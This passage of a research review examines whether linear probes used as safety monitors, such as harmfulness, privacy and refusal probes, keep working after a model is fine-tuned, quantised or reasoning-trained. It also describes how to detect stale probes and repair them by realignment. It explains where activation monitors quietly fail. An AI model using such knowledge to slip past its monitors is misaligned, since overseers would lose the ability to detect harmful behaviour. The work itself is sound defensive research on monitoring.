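The score for strategic situation is the most informative, because it had plenty of room to rise and didn't. A small neural network used in place of the linear probe scored 0.75 before reasoning training and 0.73 after it, so the information had not moved into a non-linear form. With shuffled labels, the score never exceeded 0.56 in 999 attempts, which shows that the models represented something about strategy. The scores were equally flat in the other two models.

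The middle layers changed substantially even though the scores stayed stable. Nagar and Tan reduced the activations to two dimensions and used an F-statistic, which compares the variation between group averages with the variation within groups, to measure how strongly each property separated the positions along the main axis. At layer 12, the F-statistic for whose turn it was fell from 5,285 to 316 during training, while the one for the stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330. In later layers, the positions were again separated most strongly by whose turn it was.

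A probe can stay perfectly accurate through such a change because it reads only one direction, even if that direction accounts for little of the total variation. If the stage of the game starts to vary ten times as much, it will dominate any two-dimensional plot, but the direction for whose turn it is may not have changed. The reorganisation is therefore not evidence that a probe from the starting model would fail. The probe could fail if the new variation affected its score, and testing this requires applying it to the trained model without refitting.

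The trained models may also consider strategy despite the flat strategic score. Nagar and Tan read the activations before the model had written any reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their Qwen models, where training barely improved probes on the question but greatly improved the written answers. If the model works out its move while writing, a probe for strategic situation would need to read the end of the chain of thought.

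### A direction can be present without being used

In tic-tac-toe, the models also represented information that they did not act on. Probes separated reachable from unreachable positions perfectly at every layer, yet the models proposed ordinary moves on the unreachable ones. Nagar and Tan caution that the models had never learned to flag illegal positions, and that the probes partly picked up differences in how many pieces were on the board.

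Nagar and Tan used activation patching to find where the models choose a move. They took 100 pairs of similar positions with different best moves, ran the model on one position, and replaced its activation at the answer token with the activation from the other. With the patch at layer 25 of 28, the model gave the other position's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the patch and 12 with an activation from an unrelated position. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Shifting the activations along the middle-layer direction for whose turn it was didn't change the move either, although random shifts of the same size disrupted it. The model apparently didn't choose its move in the middle layers, where GRPO had reorganised the activations most.

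Reasoning training can also make a model start using a direction that its base model already had. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a solution and reconsiders, often after a word such as "Wait". They computed a direction for backtracking from the activations of base Llama-3.1-8B. Adding this direction to the activations caused backtracking in DeepSeek's distilled version of the model but not in the base model. They also report that the direction doesn't work simply by making particular words more likely.

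A simplified model shows how steering along a direction can cause backtracking in a reasoning-trained model but not in its base model. Suppose later layers turn an activation x into a tendency to backtrack equal to r·x, where r is a vector set by the weights of those layers. Adding a multiple α of a direction v changes the tendency by α(r·v). If r is at right angles to v in the base model, steering does nothing there. If training then turns r towards v, the same steering makes the reasoning-trained model backtrack, even if the activations have not changed. In that case, a probe along v would give identical scores in both models, because it measures only whether activations vary along v, not whether later layers respond to v.

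The experiment used a distilled successor, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone has the same effect. Steering also adds a push that may be larger than any the model produces by itself. It shows that the distilled model can respond to the direction, but doesn't show that the direction causes its normal backtracking. Ward and colleagues suspect that several directions work together.

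Someone who steered the base model with the backtracking direction would conclude that it did nothing and might discard the probe, although the same direction influences behaviour in the reasoning model. The opposite mistake is possible with refusal, since Du and colleagues found that the base model's direction mostly failed to make instruction-tuned models refuse. When validating a frozen probe, developers therefore can't substitute a causal test on the base model, or a high frozen AUC, for a causal test on the successor.

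### Sentiment

Sentiment would suit a transfer test because probes for it are easy to build and there is no obvious reason why training with mathematics rewards would change how a model represents it. Neither Nabi nor Chan and colleagues fitted a sentiment probe. The embedding study uses MTEB, a large collection of text tasks, but reports only overall scores, so results for any sentiment tasks cannot be separated out. Even separate scores would come from models retrained for embeddings, not from a frozen probe on a reasoning model.

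A 2023 study by Tigges and colleagues found evidence that sentiment can be read linearly in models without reasoning training. Hong and colleagues cite it alongside work on truth and safety. The finding suggests that a sentiment probe would work on a base model, but it doesn't show whether the sentiment direction stays in place during further training.

Results for other concepts suggest that a frozen sentiment probe would probably still rank texts well on a reasoning-trained successor. Frozen probes for truth survived instruction tuning, those for harmful requests survived distillation, and the news-topic probe transferred relatively well across prolonged reinforcement learning. This analogy is weaker for the probe's threshold than for its ranking. It is also weaker for a successor trained in conversational tone as well as mathematics, since a change in how the model handles praise or complaints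 could directly affect how it represents sentiment.

A useful sentiment test would need to avoid the word-count problem in Nabi's data. Almost any probe would succeed on almost any successor if the reviews were full of words like "excellent" and "awful". The sentiment of phrases such as "not bad at all" and "not good at all" depends on how the words combine, so it would be more informative to train a probe on plain reviews and test it on pairs like these. Running this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and both its distilled and reinforcement-learning successors would separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

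## Detecting and repairing a probe that no longer works

Frozen probes for truth and for harmful requests mostly kept their accuracy when developers trained a base model further. Duan instead tested what happens to a chat model's existing probes when someone modifies the model. After fine-tuning, 45% of those probes had lost at least 0.05 AUC. In a smaller follow-up, Duan repaired every probe that needed it, using no new labels.

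### Duan's benchmark

Duan fitted four kinds of linear probe on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The harmfulness probe used labels from WildGuardMix. The privacy probe detected concrete personal details in otherwise similar text. The refusal-compliance probe separated XSTest's unsafe prompts from their safe lookalikes, the same task as Tsatsos's probes. The high-stakes probe separated high-stakes from low-stakes synthetic prompts on the same topics.

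Each dataset had up to 1,000 prompts, 70% of them for training. The probes read the last token of the prompt in chat format, at layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. At each layer Duan fitted five probes, each on a random 85% of the training prompts.

Duan then changed the models in 12 ways. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to reduce the computing resources it needs. Three were LoRA adapters, one each trained on general instructions, safe refusals, and rewriting text to remove personal details. Another three were the same adapters merged into the model's weights. The last was a QLoRA adapter, trained on safety data on top of a quantised model. None of the changes involved reinforcement learning or reasoning training.

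Three of the quantised versions did not exist for Gemma, which left 2,520 cases. Duan called a probe stale if its AUC fell by 0.05 or more, or ended below 0.70. Every probe that ended below 0.70 had also fallen by at least 0.05, so the "big drop" column below gives the total share of stale probes.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | Big drop | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
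| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Separate and merged adapters broke almost exactly the same probes, so the cause is the change in the weights, not how the software applies it. The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning also doesn't depend on the exact 0.05 cut-off, since quantisation stayed below 7% and every kind of fine-tuning stayed above 35% with any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07.

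The four concepts differed almost as much:

| Probe | Median AUC before | Median change | Big drop | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates mix quantisation with fine-tuning. Quantisation caused only 16 of the 768 large drops, so after fine-tuning alone at least 82% of the privacy probes went stale, compared with at most 12% of the refusal-compliance probes. A typical privacy probe lost about 31% of its class separation, a harmfulness or high-stakes probe about 12%, and a refusal-compliance probe about 8%. The compressed AUC scale therefore does not explain why the privacy probes did so badly.

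In 42 cases Duan refitted a probe on the updated model, and it recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC.

### Why these probes failed when others transferred

Whether a probe survives an update depends partly on the concept it detects. Duan suggests that personal details are a narrow, surface-level feature that may lie along directions with little variation, which training can easily displace. In the repair experiment, the privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC under each of the three updates, not all of which involved privacy data. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) also cites work on privacy filters by Das and Fioretto, whose probes from base Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy at most layers of the Instruct version. Truth probes survived the same kind of update.

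But probes for a concept can stay accurate after one update and fail after another. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos trained XSTest probes on Qwen2.5 models and then fine-tuned the models to refuse. On the 7B model, LoRA fine-tuning on 256 refusal examples lowered the probes' AUC by 0.081. DeepSeek's distillation used about 800,000 reasoning samples and lowered the AUC of Tsatsos's XSTest probes by at most 0.011. So the amount of training text is a poor predictor of how much a probe will degrade. What the model learns from the text probably matters more. Duan's harmfulness probes support this, since they got worse mainly after safety training, but Duan's refusal-compliance probes are evidence against it, since they stayed stable after similar training.

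Transfer also seems to depend on which checkpoint the probe was trained on. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across the training stages of OLMo, an open model family. The base model's direction had a cosine of 0.72 (7B) or 0.83 (32B) with those of the later checkpoints, while the supervised, DPO and final reasoning checkpoints had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other. Shire and Kim's measurements show a similar pattern. In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning of the base model raised a frozen probe's false alarms almost sixfold, though the prompt format changed at the same time. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the last step in both OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, changed false alarms by 10% or less and the AUC by no more than 0.0001. These were light runs on chat models, but they directly test frozen probes across reinforcement learning.

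Duan's probes failed and Tsatsos's succeeded, and both studies used AUC, so the choice of metric can't explain the difference, but it does affect how far to trust the successes. Shire and Kim set a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts and applied it unchanged after 16 public model updates, 18 cases in all. On Mistral-7B's step from base to chat model, the probe's false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUC fell by 0.006. Between two versions of the Mistral chat model, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, while its AUC fell by 0.004. Duan's criteria would not have flagged either case.

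A probe's performance also depends on the text and the token position. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) kept the model fixed and changed only the prompt around the input. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of positives it finds with the share of its flags that are correct, fell from 0.77–0.83 to 0.16–0.73. Filler text of matching length also hurt performance. If a new model comes with a new system prompt, the prompt alone could therefore break the probe.

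Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied models judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' answers. From the middle layers onwards, swapping activations between checkpoints transferred this change when the swap was made at tokens after the text, but not at the tokens of the text itself. Duan's probes used activations from the end of a chat-formatted prompt, where such changes would show up, while Tsatsos averaged activations over the last tokens of the raw text. No experiment has varied only the token position for Duan's probes, so we don't know how much it contributes to the difference in results.

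### Predicting which probes to check first

Before testing each probe on the updated model, Duan used standard machine-learning models to predict how much AUC it would lose. The inputs describe the update, the concept and the layer, and include measurements from the original model, such as the probe's AUC, the distance between the two classes and the norm of the probe's weight vector.

Duan scored the predictions by their Spearman correlation with the actual losses, which is 1 when the two fall in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Duan then compared the predictions with simple lookup tables, such as one giving the average loss for the same update, concept and layer.

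| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One concept | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

The predictor beat the lookup table by Duan's preset margin of 0.05 in every test except the one on an unseen model, which is the test that matters most to someone with a different model. With only two models, the predictor could learn little about how models differ. The result for unseen families may also be too optimistic, because merged LoRA behaves almost exactly like LoRA and one stayed in the training data when the other was left out. A developer who could recheck only 30% of the probes would find up to 38 percentage points more of the failures with the predictor. The predictor has not been tested on reinforcement learning.

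After the update, a more direct check takes less work. Shire and Kim re-score the harmless prompts used to set the threshold T and compare the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores before and after the update. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of harmless prompts above the threshold is 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ). For example, if every score rises by one standard deviation, a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts now flags about 9%.

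The check flags a probe if its estimated false-alarm rate at least doubles or halves. When tested on updates to base models, it caught 92% of the cases where the actual rate had doubled or halved, and correctly passed 90% of the others. A rule built on Duan's AUC criteria caught 2%. Because the check uses only harmless prompts, it can miss a probe that has stopped recognising harmful ones.

### Realignment step by step

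Duan's repair leaves the probe alone and maps the updated model's activations back towards the original model's.

1. Collect prompts, without labels, that are not in the test set.
2. Run each prompt through the original model and the updated one, and save both activations at the probe's layer and token.
3. Fit a matrix A and an offset c so that, for each prompt, Ax′ + c is close to x, where x is the original activation and x′ the updated one.
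4. Give Ax′ + c to the frozen probe in place of x′.
5. Score the result on held-out labelled prompts.

Repairing the probe requires either the original model or its saved activations for prompts that can be run again. Each prompt's activations from the two models must be paired, but the prompts don't need to be labeled as harmful or harmless.

Duan does not specify how to fit A, so Shire and Kim tried two standard methods. Ridge regression allows any matrix and penalises large entries. For Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 coordinates, A has about 12.8 million entries, so the fit depends heavily on the penalty. Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. It needs paired examples and equal dimensions, and it assumes a linear relation between the two spaces, according to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026). An updated model keeps its original dimensions,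 and paired examples are easy to get. Unrelated models are harder to align. In *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), Procrustes alignment raised the correlation between truth-related probe weights from Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B to only 0.31.

Duan tried the repair on 216 cases, of which 111 needed it. All 111 met a lenient standard for success, which was recovering at least half the lost AUC. The scores are more convincing, with privacy probes returning to 0.853–0.861 (0.855 before the update) and harmfulness probes to 0.954–0.958 (0.951 before). Random rotations, and maps fitted after shuffling how activations were paired, made the probes much worse.

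Realignment did not reliably restore thresholds. In Shire and Kim's tests, ridge maps left the false-alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 comparisons, and Procrustes maps did so in 13. Ridge regression may have done worse because it pulls its predictions towards the average, which narrows the spread of scores. Shire and Kim also cite a concurrent study of frozen probes across supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages. In that study, label-free alignment closed much of the gap to a refitted probe, but it sometimes fell short of the refitted probe or did worse than no repair.

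### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a probe scores an activation (x₁, x₂) as x₁ − x₂ and flags anything above zero. It classifies four prompts perfectly on the original model. One update to the model adds 4 to the first coordinate of every activation and triples the second, and another rotates every activation by 90 degrees.

| Prompt | Original | Score | Shifted and stretched | Score | Rotated | Score |
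|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (3, 2) | 1 | (7, 6) | 1 | (−2, 3) | −5 |
| Harmful B | (−1, −2) | 1 | (3, −6) | 9 | (2, −1) | 3 |
| Harmless C | (1, 2) | −1 | (5, 6) | −1 | (−2, 1) | −3 |
| Harmless D | (−3, −2) | −1 | (1, −6) | 7 | (2, −3) | 5 |

After the shift and stretch, the AUC is 0.75 and the probe wrongly flags D. Matching each coordinate's mean and standard deviation to their original values repairs the probe. The first coordinate now averages 4 instead of 0, and the second has a standard deviation of 6 instead of 2. Subtracting 4 from the first and dividing the second by 3 restores every original activation, so the original scores return and the old threshold works again. This requires only a batch of prompts, not paired activations.

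The batch must contain the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts as the original one. If it contained only C and D, the first coordinate would average 3, and matching the means and spreads would give C a score of 0.24, so the probe would flag it. Shire and Kim found that recomputing the means and spreads worked in practice only when the mix of classes matched.

After the rotation, the frozen probe's AUC is 0.25. Matching means and spreads changes the scores slightly but leaves them in the same order, so the AUC stays at 0.25. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that brings the four updated activations closest to the corresponding original activations. Here, it turns them back by 90 degrees, which makes the distance zero, and the frozen probe works again.

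### What a successful realignment shows

After realignment, the probe's score is w·(Ax′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·x′ + (w·c + b), which is a linear probe on the updated model with weights Aᵀw and offset w·c + b. If this probe works on held-out prompts, the concept has moved but is still linearly readable in the updated activations, because they are the probe's only input. A developer can compute the new weights and offset once, so realignment adds no computation per input. For Procrustes, *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) gives the same construction and stresses that the offset has to change along with the weights.

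A ridge map can overstate how much of the original representation survived in the updated model. If the updated model no longer represents harmfulness but still represents words such as "bomb", a ridge map could learn to predict the original harmfulness coordinate from those words, and the frozen probe would seem to recover. A text-only baseline on the same prompts helps rule this out. Procrustes is less prone to this problem because it cannot amplify some features and suppress others.

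If realignment fails to restore a probe, that is weak evidence that the updated model has lost the information the probe detected. The prompts used for realignment may have been too few or too unlike the monitor's inputs, or the relation between the two models' activations may not be linear. Fitting a new probe on the updated model is a better test.

### An order for the repairs

| Step | What it costs | Sign that it is not enough |
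|---|---|---|
| 1. Score the frozen probe on a small labelled set, by AUC and at the old threshold | A few hundred labelled prompts, reusable after every update | The AUC or the accuracy at the old threshold has fallen |
| 2. Compare it with a probe fitted on the updated model | Labelled training prompts, run through the new model | The new probe clearly ranks better, so a new threshold alone won't help |
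| 3. Reset the threshold | About 1,000 prompts known to be harmless | False alarms return to the target, but the probe still misses many more harmful prompts than the new probe does |
| 4. Realign, then reset the threshold again | Unlabelled prompts run through both models | The AUC on held-out prompts stays below the new probe's |
| 5. Refit and validate | Enough labels for training and a full round of testing | The refitted probe is also near chance |

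The labelled set in step 1 should not be too small. With 50 prompts of each class, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a drop of 0.05 could be noise. Scoring the same prompts on both models reduces the noise in the difference. The set should also cover each kind of text the monitor will see, because a probe can fail on only some of them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes generalised less well between factual truth and sycophancy in chat models than in their base models.

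As in Tsatsos's pairs, a gap at step 2 may only mean that the concept has become easier to read. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted truth probes on OLMo-3 checkpoints and found lower error after post-training than on the base model, regardless of the number of labels. The final 32B checkpoint was the reasoning model. In that case, a developer has to decide whether the improvement is worth validating again.

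Resetting a probe's threshold takes many harmless prompts because the threshold depends on the few highest scores. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold falls near the tenth-highest score with 1,000 prompts, but near the single highest with 100. Shire and Kim's resets brought false alarms back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target on average. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) likewise recommends recalibrating each release of security software on harmless samples alone, since attacks are rare and hard to label. The harmless prompts have to resemble real traffic, or the false-alarm rate will be wrong once the probe is in use.

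A developer who already has enough labels for step 2 may prefer to skip step 4 and refit the probe. Realignment is most useful when labels are scarce or when many probes read the same layer, since a single map can repair all of them.

Someone who expects frequent model updates can also train a probe that degrades less. Bakker and Louizos measure the angles between an activation and the activations of a fixed set of example prompts, combining several layers, and train the probe on those angles. After refusal training, the AUC of these probes fell by 0.033 to 0.042 on Qwen2.5-3B, less than half the drop for ordinary probes, and by at most 0.012 on the 7B model. Recomputing the example prompts' activations on the updated model did not reliably help.

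If refitted probes also fail at other layers and token positions, the monitor needs a replacement that doesn't depend on activations, such as a separate model that reads the text.
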